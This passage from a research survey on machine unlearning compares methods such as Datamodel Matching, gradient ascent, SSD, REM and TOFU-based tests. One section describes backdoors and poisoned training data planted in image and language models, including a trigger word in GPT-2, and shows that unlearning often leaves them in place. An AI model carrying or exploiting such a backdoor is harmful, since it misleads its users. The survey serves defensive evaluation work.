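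Hayes and colleagues then tried giving each of the 100 random strings its own stopping point. To supply the missing targets, they measured the average log probability that models never trained on the strings gave to each one. At every step of gradient ascent, they updated the network only on strings whose log probability was still above that average. (A caption in the paper lists the method as fine-tuning on the retain set, but that method doesn't train on the strings to be forgotten, so there would be none to leave out.) They stopped once more than half of the strings had dropped out. Afterward, most strings were so far from their targets that an attacker could trivially identify them.

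Individual stopping points improved unlearning, but U-LiRA was still right more than 75 percent of the time. Hayes and colleagues do not count this as a success.

It failed because the log probability of many strings kept falling after they had been left out of the updates. The network was probably learning to give *any* random string a high loss. All the examples share the same weights, so leaving one out of the updates does not keep its log probability fixed. Besides knowing the targets, the method needs a way to raise an example's log probability again once it has fallen too far.

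### Matching a retrained model's outputs

*Oracle Matching*, which Georgiev and colleagues introduced in 2024, has such a pull. The "oracle" is the retrained model. The algorithm assumes access to the oracle's outputs, though not its weights, and fine-tunes the original model to minimize

average over x of ‖f(x; w) − f(x; w_r)‖²

where f gives the logits for all classes, w is the current set of weights and w_r the retrained model's. The average covers the forget set and a small random sample of the retain set. The loss is lowest when every output is on target and rises in both directions, so an example that overshoots meets a force that pushes it back.

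On CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet, Oracle Matching came close to the retrained models' output distributions on forgotten, retained and validation images. It used less than 5 percent of the computation of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60 percent to do as well on the forget set. Images still reached their targets at different speeds, but most then stayed there, so the exact stopping time mattered much less. Matching outputs on a sample of retained images equal to about 4 percent of the dataset was enough to match them on most of the images outside the sample.

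The loss has to include the examples to be forgotten. Georgiev and colleagues showed why with a linear regression that had 400 weights and 100 training examples, five of which were to be forgotten. Less than 0.01 percent of the change that unlearning required lay in directions that the retained examples could influence, so matching the retrained model on those examples alone made almost no progress. Combining gradient descent on the retained examples with gradient ascent on the forgotten ones at first moved the weights quickly towards the retrained solution, but they then went past it and diverged.

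Oracle Matching is not a usable unlearning method by itself, because it requires the retrained model, and anyone who has that model has no need to unlearn. Its success shows that a network with nearly the right outputs exists close to the original, and that ordinary training can find it quickly if the targets are available.

### Predicting the targets

*Datamodel Matching*, from the same paper, replaces the retrained model's outputs with predictions. These come from *data attribution*, which estimates how a model's output depends on each of its training examples. A *linear datamodel* for an input x predicts the output of a model trained on any subset S of the data as

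f̂_x(S) = β₀(x) + Σ_{i∈S} β_i(x)

Each coefficient β_i(x) is the amount that training on example i adds to the output on x. Removing the forget set F removes its coefficients from the sum, so the predicted target is

h(x) = f(x; w_o) − Σ_{i∈F} β_i(x)

where w_o stands for the original model's weights. Suppose the original model gives a photograph a logit of 4.6 for the right class, or a probability of 0.99. The forget set contains the photograph itself, with a coefficient of 2.0, and two similar ones with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The target is then 4.6 − 2.8 = 1.8, or a probability of 0.86. A retained photograph gets its own target in the same way, which will be lower than its current output if the forgotten ones had helped it.

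The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train many models on random halves of the training data and record their outputs.
2. For each input and class, fit the coefficients by linear regression, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero.
3. When a deletion request arrives, calculate h(x) for the forget set and a sample of the retain set.
4. Fine-tune the original model to match these targets, as in Oracle Matching.

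A developer could skip the last step and subtract the coefficients from the original model's outputs. But the developer would then have to keep the original model, which a privacy request may forbid, and fit a new datamodel for every new input.

#### Results

Datamodel Matching nearly equaled full retraining on KLoM, which measures the distance between the outputs of unlearned and retrained models. It did much better than gradient ascent, fine-tuning and SCRUB, which often scored worse than the original model with no unlearning. The comparison favored these older methods in one respect, because Georgiev and colleagues tuned them separately for each forget set but fixed most of Datamodel Matching's settings after an initial search.

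The experiments used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10. Three were random, and six contained related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Retrained models had a test accuracy of about 88.5 percent for all nine sets. SCRUB's accuracy fell to about 82 percent for two of the sets, and gradient ascent's fell to 11 percent for one, which is close to guessing among ten classes. Datamodel Matching stayed between 89.4 and 90 percent, which is slightly too accurate, since a method that reproduced retraining exactly would also reproduce the retrained model's mistakes.

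The largest remaining errors were on some of the retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on predicted outputs partly undoes the original model's overfitting to those images, whereas a retrained model would still overfit to them.

#### The cost of the predictions

The published computing times leave out the first two steps. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models for their main results and tested other numbers from 1,000 to 40,000. They treat this as one-time work shared across many deletion requests, as is common in the field. KLoM improved only slowly as the number of models grew, and 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning.

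If a model trained on half the data takes half as long to train, training 1,000 of them takes as long as 500 full retrainings, so the method saves time only after a developer has handled more than 500 separate requests. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests, and they expect that after many updates the model may have changed enough to require new datamodels. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports that the method does well under a strict test but also raises concerns about the total computation it requires.

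Another version estimates the coefficients with TRAK, a technique related to influence functions, using about a thousandth of the computation. Its predictions are less accurate and it unlearns less well, but it still clearly beat the older methods. Even the most efficient attribution takes at least about as much computation as training the original model. Datamodels also need separate coefficients for every class, so extending them directly to full ImageNet or to language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens, would take a very large amount of computation.

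### Steps in the wrong direction

Gradient ascent can also fail for reasons other than missing targets. *Ascent Fails to Forget* argues that because the forget and retain sets are statistically related, ascent can move the model away from the retrained model starting at the first step, in which case no stopping time would help.

The paper proves this for a simplified logistic regression, in which the weight on a feature grows with the feature's share of the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are to be forgotten, and a feature occurs in 90 retained examples and 5 forgotten ones. Its share is 9.5 percent in the full data and 10 percent in the retain set, so retraining would raise its weight slightly. Combined descent and ascent instead subtracts the feature's share of the forget set, 5 percent, from its share of the retain set. It therefore behaves as if the share were 5 percent and lowers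 the weight. If 20 forgotten examples had the feature instead of 5, ascent would be right to lower the weight but would eventually lower it much too far.

Later fine-tuning can't always repair the damage. In another small example from the paper, two forgotten points lie exactly on top of two retained ones. Raising the loss on the forgotten pair cancels out lowering it on the retained pair, so the classifier behaves as though none of the four existed. It settles on a boundary that gets 10 of the 12 retained points right, while retraining gets 11, and it can stay stuck there even after fine-tuning. The proofs cover only very simple models. For deep networks, the paper's evidence is experimental, and most runs of gradient ascent either left the network almost unchanged or ruined it.

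When the forget set was only ten random images, a few combinations of step size and stopping time appeared to succeed, giving low KLoM scores without harming the network. The paper calls this success an illusion, because the experimenters could find those combinations only by measuring the distance to retrained models. A developer without retrained models would not know which run to keep, and a researcher who reports only the best of many runs will make the method look much better than it is.

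### What makes a forget set hard?

Some forget sets are much harder to unlearn than others. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) tested whether memorization and similarity to the retained data explain the difference.

The *memorization score* of a training example is

Pr[right label | trained with the example] − Pr[right label | trained without it]

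where the probabilities are over random training runs. An ordinary photograph scores close to 0 and a mislabeled one close to 1. If the score is low, the original model already resembles the retrained one on that example, so there is little to unlearn.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high memorization scores. To compute each method's "tug-of-war" score, they took 1 minus the accuracy gap between the unlearned and retrained models on each of the forget, retain and test sets, then multiplied the three results. A perfect score is 1. Most methods did worse as memorization rose, but random labeling and SalUn did better. These two methods sharply lower accuracy on the forget set, which suits heavily memorized images because a retrained model also gets those wrong, but they lower it too far on less memorized images.

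#### Similarity to retained data

The second explanation concerns how the network represents the images. An image's *embedding* is the list of numbers that the network computes for it just before the final layer. Zhao and colleagues define the entanglement of the two sets as

[(1/N_r) Σ_retain (φ_i − μ_r)² + (1/N_f) Σ_forget (φ_j − μ_f)²] / ½[(μ_r − μ)² + (μ_f − μ)²]

where φ is an image's embedding, N_r and N_f are the sizes of the two sets, μ_r and μ_f are their average embeddings, and μ is the average over all the training data. The top measures how widely each set spreads and the bottom how far apart their centers lie, so a high value means that the sets overlap.

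Every method did worse on highly entangled sets, and random labeling and SalUn declined most. If a forgotten image has a close neighbor in the retain set, training the network to classify the forgotten image as a truck will probably make it classify the neighbor as a truck too.

#### Groups of related examples

A low memorization score can be misleading when the forget set contains a group of similar images. If the training data contains ten nearly identical photographs, removing one barely changes the network's output, because the network learns the same thing from the other nine. Each photograph therefore has a low score, but removing all ten may change the output a great deal.

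Georgiev and colleagues found evidence of this when they predicted targets using only each image's effect on itself, which is essentially its memorization score. These predictions worked as well as full datamodels for random forget sets but were clearly worse for sets of related images, and no overall rescaling could make up the difference.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* also tested such sets. When the forget set held the images with the strongest shared influence on the network's predictions, no run of gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, showed any sign of unlearning. With a second set of influential images, some runs that combined descent and ascent made progress without breaking the network, but they used about 25 percent as much computation as retraining to remove 0.2 percent of the data.

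These results don't fully agree with the entanglement measure. A random forget set has almost the same average embedding as the retain set, so its entanglement is very high, yet it was easier to unlearn than the most influential images. The two papers used forget sets of different sizes and different measures of success, so their findings don't yet give a single ranking of difficulty.

#### Splitting up the forget set

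Real deletion requests will usually mix easy and hard examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose RUM (refined-unlearning meta-algorithm), which sorts the forget set by memorization score, divides it into groups and unlearns them one after another. They tested it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each of three levels of memorization. As a control, they split the same images at random. The table gives the tug-of-war scores.

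| Method | All at once | Three random groups | Three groups by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Random splitting made every method worse, so the gain comes from grouping similar examples rather than from working in smaller batches. Choosing a different method for each group raised the score to 0.965. The best combination was doing nothing for the least memorized images, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorized.

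These scores are average accuracies, and the accompanying membership test was a population test. They show that RUM reduces the larger mismatches between groups, but not that individual images reach their targets. Leaving the easy group alone is also risky if it contains many copies of the same thing.

*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) criticizes RUM because its memorization scores take too much computation and because it considers only relations between examples, not how the network's representation of a single example changes. Zhao and colleagues had already partly answered the first objection by replacing the scores with a measure of the network's confidence, which takes less computation and gave similar gains.

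#### Worst-case forget sets

*Challenging Forgets* (2024) uses optimization to search for the hardest forget set instead of guessing what makes one hard. Each training example gets a variable equal to 1 if it is in the forget set and 0 otherwise. An inner optimization unlearns the chosen examples while trying to preserve the network's performance on the others. An outer optimization adjusts the variables to make unlearning as difficult as possible. This search gives a stricter test than random sampling, but it doesn't explain why some examples are harder to unlearn.

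Datasets as easy as MNIST are at the other extreme. *Ascent Fails to Forget* attributes the problem to MNIST's many near-duplicate digits. Even when retraining left out 10 percent of the training data, the original models were about as close to the retrained ones on the forget set as on validation images.

#### Larger networks

Alon and Dar found that networks with more capacity usually unlearn better, even though they memorize more. They varied the width of ResNets and of a simple three-layer network, and tuned five unlearning methods separately for each width. They then compared networks that fitted at least 99.9 percent of their training data with narrow ones that got more than 10 percent of it wrong.

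Wide networks usually offered a better balance between privacy and test accuracy. Narrow networks sometimes had good privacy scores after unlearning, but mainly because they had memorized little in the first place. Wide networks were also better at dropping unwanted labels when the method used the forget set. ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which doesn't use the forget set, failed to drop them.

To find out why, Alon and Dar mapped the networks' predictions before and after unlearning, at 2,500 points on each of 300 planes through the space of possible images. In wide networks, the predictions changed mostly near the forgotten images. Narrow networks are less able to change predictions in one small region without changing them elsewhere. This is consistent with the success of Oracle Matching, which also depends on small adjustments to an existing network. But Alon and Dar's privacy test compares the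 losses of forgotten and unseen images as groups, and they tuned the methods to bring the groups' average losses closer together. A wide network could do well on the test and have similar average losses even if it had forgotten many individual images too little or too much.

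## Can unlearning undo the effect of poisoned training data?

Most of the tests so far examine how a network treats the forgotten examples themselves. Corrupted training data allow a different test, because a few bad examples can change what a network does on inputs it never trained on, for instance by lowering its overall accuracy or causing one particular mistake. *Data poisoning* means planting such examples on purpose. A tester who plants them knows which examples are to blame and can measure the harm before unlearning. A network retrained without them would not show the harm, so successful unlearning should remove it.

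In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) ran this test on eight methods: fine-tuning on the retain set, fine-tuning with random noise added to each update, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, CF-k, EU-k and selective synaptic dampening (SSD). SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. The researchers gave every method the complete list of corrupted examples.

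The image model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data. The language model was a GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned for ten passes to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each method could use up to 10 percent of the computation used for the original training or fine-tuning. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this generous, since a tenth of the training run of a large modern model is still a lot of computation.

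The experiments used four kinds of corruption, usually in 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the training data. *Indiscriminate* corruption lowers a network's accuracy on all test images. *Targeted* corruption makes the network misclassify one chosen test image. A *backdoor* makes a language model give a wrong answer whenever a trigger word appears. *Gaussian noise* does no noticeable harm but leaves a trace that a tester can look for.

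### The Gaussian measure

The measure works as follows for images:

1. Choose some training images, add random noise to every pixel, and keep a record of the noise ξ added to each image. The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Train the network on the noisy images, with their correct labels, together with the rest of the data.
3. Unlearn all the noisy images.
4. Give the unlearned network the clean version of each image, and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels. This shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
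5. Calculate how well the gradient lines up with the recorded noise:

s = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies the two lists pixel by pixel and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

For an image with three pixels, noise of (1.2, −0.5, 0.9), σ = 1 and a gradient of (−2, 1, −2), whose length is 3, s is −4.7/3, or about −1.57. If the network has kept nothing of the noise, g and ξ are independent, and s follows the standard normal distribution N(0,1) whatever the gradient is. A value at least this far from zero would then occur about one time in nine, so a single image is weak evidence that the network has kept any of the noise. Under the same condition, the average of s over many images should be close to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this average the Gaussian Unlearning Score.

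The tester knows the right answer without retraining, because a model retrained without the noise must give values that follow N(0,1). In one experiment with 750 noisy images, fresh noise gave an average of 0.013. The recorded noise gave −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy fine-tuning. Both averages are negative because adding the recorded noise to a clean image produces the version the network trained on, where its loss is lower. Chance alone would typically move an average of 750 values by about 0.04, so most of the trace clearly survived.

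The calculation takes about half a minute for a ResNet-18 and needs no shadow models. But the tester has to add the noise before training, so the measure is useful for auditing a method but not for checking whether an ordinary photograph has been removed from an existing network. A score of zero doesn't prove complete removal either, since a badly damaged network might also have gradients unrelated to the noise.

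### What the eight methods removed

To compare methods, Pawelczyk and colleagues set a cut-off on s that wrongly flags 1 percent of fresh noise samples, then measured the share of the recorded noise it flags. If unlearning were complete, that share would also be 1 percent. The table shows this share for the ResNet-18 with noise in 1.5 percent of its training images, and test accuracy after unlearning those images. The last column gives test accuracy after unlearning indiscriminate corruption in 2.5 percent of the images. All figures are percentages.

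| Model | Recorded noise flagged | Test accuracy, noise | Test accuracy, indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.8 | – | 69.6 |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.8 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 1.5 | 87.3 | 10.0 |
| CF-k | 2.7 | 90.2 | 63.8 |
| EU-k | 2.6 | 88.8 | 43.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8 | 62.1 | 10.0 |

No method matched retraining on both tests. Fine-tuning repaired most of the indiscriminate damage but had no effect on the noise trace. Noisy fine-tuning removed the most noise but left the network with indiscriminate corruption no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. CF-k and EU-k made that network worse. SCRUB partly repaired the indiscriminate damage, raising accuracy from 69.6 to 84.2 percent in Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as failing completely against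 this corruption. SSD did not remove the noise at any setting they tried.

None of the methods removed the targeted corruption from the image model. Gradient ascent reduced it but lowered test accuracy by well over ten points. This part of the evidence is more limited, because the corruption had worked on only about 30 percent of the chosen test images before unlearning, and the rest could not be used to test whether unlearning worked.

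The backdoor in GPT-2 also survived. EU-k cut the model's accuracy to zero, probably because resetting its last layers ruined its ability to produce text. For Gaussian noise, the researchers gave GPT-2 an output layer for classification and added the noise to the numbers that represent the words. Noisy fine-tuning then removed much of the trace when 2.5 percent of the reviews were noisy, but accuracy fell to 81.4 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for retraining. The trace was faint even before unlearning. A cut-off that flagged 10 percent of fresh noise flagged only 14.3 percent of the recorded noise, which leaves little room to tell good methods from bad ones.

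Pawelczyk and colleagues see some signs that unlearning could remove corrupted data efficiently, but conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. More computation might help some of them, as noisy fine-tuning generally removed more noise when it ran longer. The eight methods also did not include every strong candidate. *MUBox* (2025) tested the removal of 2,500 or 5,000 wrongly labeled images from a ResNet-18, again with all of them identified, and found that ℓ1-sparse unlearning best combined removal with accuracy. Its results also varied greatly with the type of corruption.

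### Passing a membership test with the harm intact

Most of the eight methods did well on a standard population test of membership, which is based on the network's loss. But at a false positive rate of 1 percent, this test could barely detect the images even before unlearning, so its failure to detect them afterwards was little evidence that unlearning had worked.

A stronger attack might not solve the problem, because the harm may lie in a rule that the network applies to all inputs. Suppose a network has learned from planted images that a small mark in the corner means "truck". It will call new marked images trucks as confidently as the ones it trained on. An attacker who compares the two groups finds no difference, so the unlearning method passes even though the network is wrong about both. Comparing the network's answers on marked images with a retrained model's would reveal the failure.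 Yoon and colleagues value poisoning tests because these tests check whether the data still influences the model's behavior, not just whether the model avoids certain outputs.

*The Unseen Threat* (2026) studied networks trained only on clean data and found that slightly altered test images could still be used to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. This partly answers the objection that poisoned data is unusually hard to remove, and so a poor guide to ordinary data.

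### Why corruption survives

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations, which they tested on simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. The first is that corrupted examples move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing them takes more steps than the budget allows. In a logistic regression on features from a ResNet-18, removing 384 corrupted examples required a larger change to the weights than removing 384 random clean ones. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) supports the general idea by proving that, with noisy fine-tuning, an example needs more steps to unlearn the more it may have influenced the model. But the number of steps grows only logarithmically with that influence, so a larger shift need not take far longer to undo.

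The second explanation is that updates from clean data point in the wrong direction. In a linear regression, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared 1,000 corrupted examples with 3,200 clean ones, chosen so that removing either group required an equally large change to the model. For the corrupted group, the updates from clean data were almost at right angles to the required change, so training on clean data would make hardly any progress. Georgiev and colleagues found much the same in their own linear regression.

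This could explain why fine-tuning leaves targeted corruption in place, but it doesn't explain the failure of gradient ascent or NegGrad+, which do use the corrupted examples. It also doesn't fit well with the results for deep networks, because the corruption in the linear regression was indiscriminate, and fine-tuning largely repaired that kind of corruption in the ResNet-18.

### When only some of the corrupted data is known

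*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines *corrective unlearning* as removing the effect of all the corrupted data when only a sample of it has been identified. The paper measures success by accuracy on the affected kind of input, judged by the true labels, and on everything else. Privacy is not a goal, since nobody needs to hide that a corrupted example was once in the data.

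Goel and colleagues tested how well retraining works when some poisoned examples remain undiscovered in the retain set. They planted a trigger in 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Retraining without the identified images did not help until the researchers had identified more than 80 percent of the 500. About 100 leftover images, or 0.2 percent of the data, were enough for the new network to learn to respond to the trigger. When the researchers instead swapped labels between cats and dogs, retraining helped gradually more as they identified more of the mislabeled images.

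SSD was the exception. For each weight, it compares the Fisher information on the forget set, I_f, with that on the training data, I. It changes only the weights for which I_f is more than a times I, and multiplies them by

min(b · I / I_f, 1)

where a and b are constants that the user chooses. With b at 10, a weight that matters 800 times as much to the forget set shrinks to an eightieth of its size.

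SSD removed the trigger when only 10 percent of the planted images were known, and it took under two minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. But it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about nine points and had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs. The trigger depended on a few weights with ratios as high as 800, while the confusion was spread over many weights, none with a ratio above 200. SSD later failed against the corruptions of Pawelczyk and colleagues, even when every corrupted example was identified, which suggests that its success depends on a simple trigger.

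Goel and colleagues also assumed that the identified examples were a random sample of the corrupted ones and that no clean example had been flagged by mistake. An attacker who makes some corrupted examples easier to find than others would break the first assumption. If the corruption is subtle, finding the other corrupted examples from a small sample may be impossible.

### Methods that do better

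Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, refined SSD for removing triggers and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, showed that such methods work well only on a narrow range of tasks. They varied both the share of corrupted data identified and the *regularity* of that data, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, and any that remain do little harm beyond the mislabeled examples. Leaving even a few examples with a trigger can restore its whole effect, because their regularity is high.

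Their method, REM, adds new neurons to the network and uses NPO, the fading form of gradient ascent, to weaken the corruption in the original part. It then repairs the network by training on all the data, including any undiscovered corruption. During this step, all the identified corrupted examples pass through the same set of new neurons, which learns the corruption in place of the original part. Finally, REM discards the new neurons.

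Each score in the table is test accuracy multiplied by accuracy on the corrupted images, measured against their true labels. The scores are averaged over three levels of regularity and ten values for the share of corrupted images identified, from 10 to 100 percent.

| Method | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| REM | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| NPO | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.5 | 67.1 |
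| Retraining without the identified part | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| SCRUB | 42.7 | 55.3 |
| Potion | 36.2 | – |
| No unlearning | 31.7 | 51.0 |

REM used the same settings throughout, which matters because a developer may not know what kind of corruption is present. Gradient ascent did fairly well on average but failed completely on some kinds of corruption.

Other methods need less of the original data. CUTS, from Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, needs none, but the developer must know the type of corruption and reproduce it in a small set of new images. CUTS trains the network on these to make the problem worse, then moves the weights the opposite way:

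w_u = w_o − α(w_p − w_o)

where w_o are the original weights, w_p the weights after the extra training, and α the size of the correction. On CLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of images, CUTS nearly eliminated triggers with little loss of accuracy. With wrong labels, it recovered on average 69 percent of the accuracy lost in CLIP but only 35 percent in networks trained from random weights. On a set of clothing photographs with real labeling errors, it gained 2.8 points, while simply fine-tuning on correctly labeled images gained 5.2.

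*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* focuses on finding the poisoned data. Its method alters one affected test image and looks for training examples whose estimated influence on that image drops sharply. Retraining without those examples reliably removed three kinds of corruption from image models, but it saves no computation.

Repairing a poisoned language model requires restoring its earlier knowledge as well as removing false information. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 3,000 passages with false statements about 50 famous people, then applied unlearning methods using those passages but no correct facts. Gradient ascent removed the false statements but did not restore the model's earlier knowledge. NPO restored it in most cases, especially for facts the model had originally given with high confidence.

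Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, but not NPO, REM or CUTS. The experiments supporting REM and CUTS used wrong labels and simple triggers, so it is still unknown whether either method would remove the targeted corruption that survived all eight.

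## Does the data leave a language model?

The researchers who planted false statements in language models knew exactly which passages contained them, but ordinary training text is much harder to trace. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses trillions of tokens from the web, and the same fact may appear in many documents. To build a retrained model, a developer would have to find all the documents in the forget set and repeat pretraining without them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. Tests that need many retrained models are even less feasible. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, ruled out the 2023 competition's method for language models because it requires more than 500 copies of the model.

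Researchers get around this by testing unlearning on fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on a small dataset it has never seen, then have it unlearn part of that dataset. They fine-tune another copy, the *reference model*, only on the rest and use it in place of the retrained model.

This task is easier than a real deletion request because the researchers have a complete list of what to remove, no other document states the same facts, and the model learned them last. A method that fails here is unlikely to work on pretraining data, and success here doesn't guarantee that it will.

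### Forgetting invented authors

The best-known dataset of this kind is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers specified details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs because GPT-4's first attempts were too alike, with most authors born in the 1970s and many book titles containing "echoes" or "whispers". The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data).

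Fine-tuning teaches the models these facts well, as Maini and colleagues showed using ROUGE-L, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards. The smaller Phi-1.5 went from 0.44 to 0.87. Neither model had been trained on text about the authors before fine-tuning, so a moderate score is not evidence that a model has retained any of the facts. The early scores are well above zero probably because answers repeat names and phrases from the questions.

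For this reason, TOFU's main measure of removal, *forget quality*, compares the unlearned model with the reference model. The first step is to calculate a *truth ratio* for each question in the forget set:

R = [average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)] / P(right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and the exponent corrects for the number of tokens in it. GPT-4 writes five wrong answers and a paraphrase of the right one, which is needed because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording in the training data. For example, one invented author writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives the genre as romance. If the corrected probability is 0.8 for the right answer and averages 0.4 for the wrong ones, R is 0.5. A model that was not trained on any text about this author might assign 0.4 to all six answers, which makes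 R 1.

The second step compares the two models' truth ratios over the whole forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value t at which the models differ most in their share of questions with a ratio below t. It converts that gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is called the forget quality. A score near 1 means the test found no difference, while a score below 0.05 conventionally counts as a difference. For Llama-2-7B and the largest forget set, comparing the reference model with one trained on all 200 authors gave a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

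Maini and colleagues tried four methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the outputs on retained authors, and training the model to say that it does not know. None reached 0.05 on the two-author forget set, even after ten passes. Some methods scored well on the larger forget sets, but only after the model had lost so much ability that it was useless, and some models began producing gibberish after two passes. When they used gradient difference to remove ten authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the other invented authors worsened most, answers about real authors less, and answers about general facts hardly at all.

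Newer methods score much higher. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested six methods on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. NPO and two related methods, SimNPO (a simplified version) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers), scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three forget sets. RMU, which redirects the model's internal activity on the forget set, scored between 0.466 and 0.765. The other two methods add material to the prompt instead of changing the weights, and their scores fell almost to zero as the forget set grew.

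### What a high score means

A high p-value is weaker evidence when the test has fewer questions. The two-author forget set has 40 questions, and the largest gap between the two distributions must reach about 0.3 before the p-value falls below 0.05. On the twenty-author set, which has 400 questions, a gap of about 0.1 is enough. A method can therefore pass on two authors with a mismatch that would make it fail on twenty. A p-value of 0.919 on 40 questions does indicate a close match, since the largest gap is then exactly five questions, or 0.125.

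But the test doesn't match ratios by question. Suppose the reference model has a ratio of 0.5 on one question and 1.5 on another, and the unlearned model has these values swapped. The two distributions are identical even though the unlearned model's ratio is wrong on both questions. Errors can cancel here, as they do in the accuracy gap for image classifiers.

The score also depends on the wording of the right answer. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. When paraphrases of the right answers were scored, the p-value rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, yet the model still recited answers from the forget set word for word, including that one author had a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. Scoring the original answers gave a much worse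 result. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ is still a clear failure, but the experiment shows that the score can improve by many orders of magnitude when the model has forgotten very little.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar mismatch. One TOFU question asked which language an author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's response still contained the key word, "English". A model that had never seen the author could have guessed that, so the example is weak evidence of memory, though it does illustrate how poorly word overlap measures meaning.

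A truth ratio covers only six prepared answers out of everything the model might say. Cho and colleagues therefore proposed a broader measure, FADE, which draws 100 answers to each question from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = E_r[log(p_r / p_u)] + E_u[log(p_u / p_r)]

Here p_r and p_u are the probabilities that the reference and unlearned models assign to an answer. E_r averages over answers drawn from the reference model, and E_u averages over answers drawn from the unlearned model. If the models are the same, FADE is zero.

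Reference models trained with different random seeds gave similar answers, such as dermatologist or photographer, when asked about the job of an invented author's father. But after gradient ascent the model repeated a single word, and after NPO it produced rambling text. None of the five methods brought FADE close to its value between two reference models, and gradient ascent and gradient difference increased it as unlearning went on. One method came close to the best possible forget quality on the largest forget set and preserved the model's utility, but it still had a poor FADE score.

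FADE is a strict standard that penalizes a model for refusing to answer, even if the refusal reveals nothing about the author, because a model never trained on facts about the author would have guessed. A high forget quality is much weaker evidence of removal. It means that, over a set of plain questions, the unlearned model favors one phrasing of the right answer over five wrong answers about as strongly as the reference model does.

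### U-LiRA on PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues applied U-LiRA, a per-example test, to the language model PaLM 2. This was practical because they only had to repeat a short fine-tuning run. Besides the 100 strings of random characters, they had planted 100 pieces of invented private information, such as the salary of a Jane Doe, and 100 false or hostile answers, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard. After 15 passes, the model could complete every planted example from its prompt.

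They fine-tuned 20 copies of the model with the planted examples and 20 without them. They then unlearned one of the three sets at a time from each of the first 20, using either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on the remaining data. They used ten unlearned copies and ten copies without the planted data to produce U-LiRA's two curves for each example, and used the rest as targets.

U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at 80 percent or more except on the random strings. For the private information and the false answers, it declined slowly as unlearning continued. A population attack was much less accurate and would have made the methods appear to work. Hayes and colleagues conclude that unlearning language is as hard as unlearning images.

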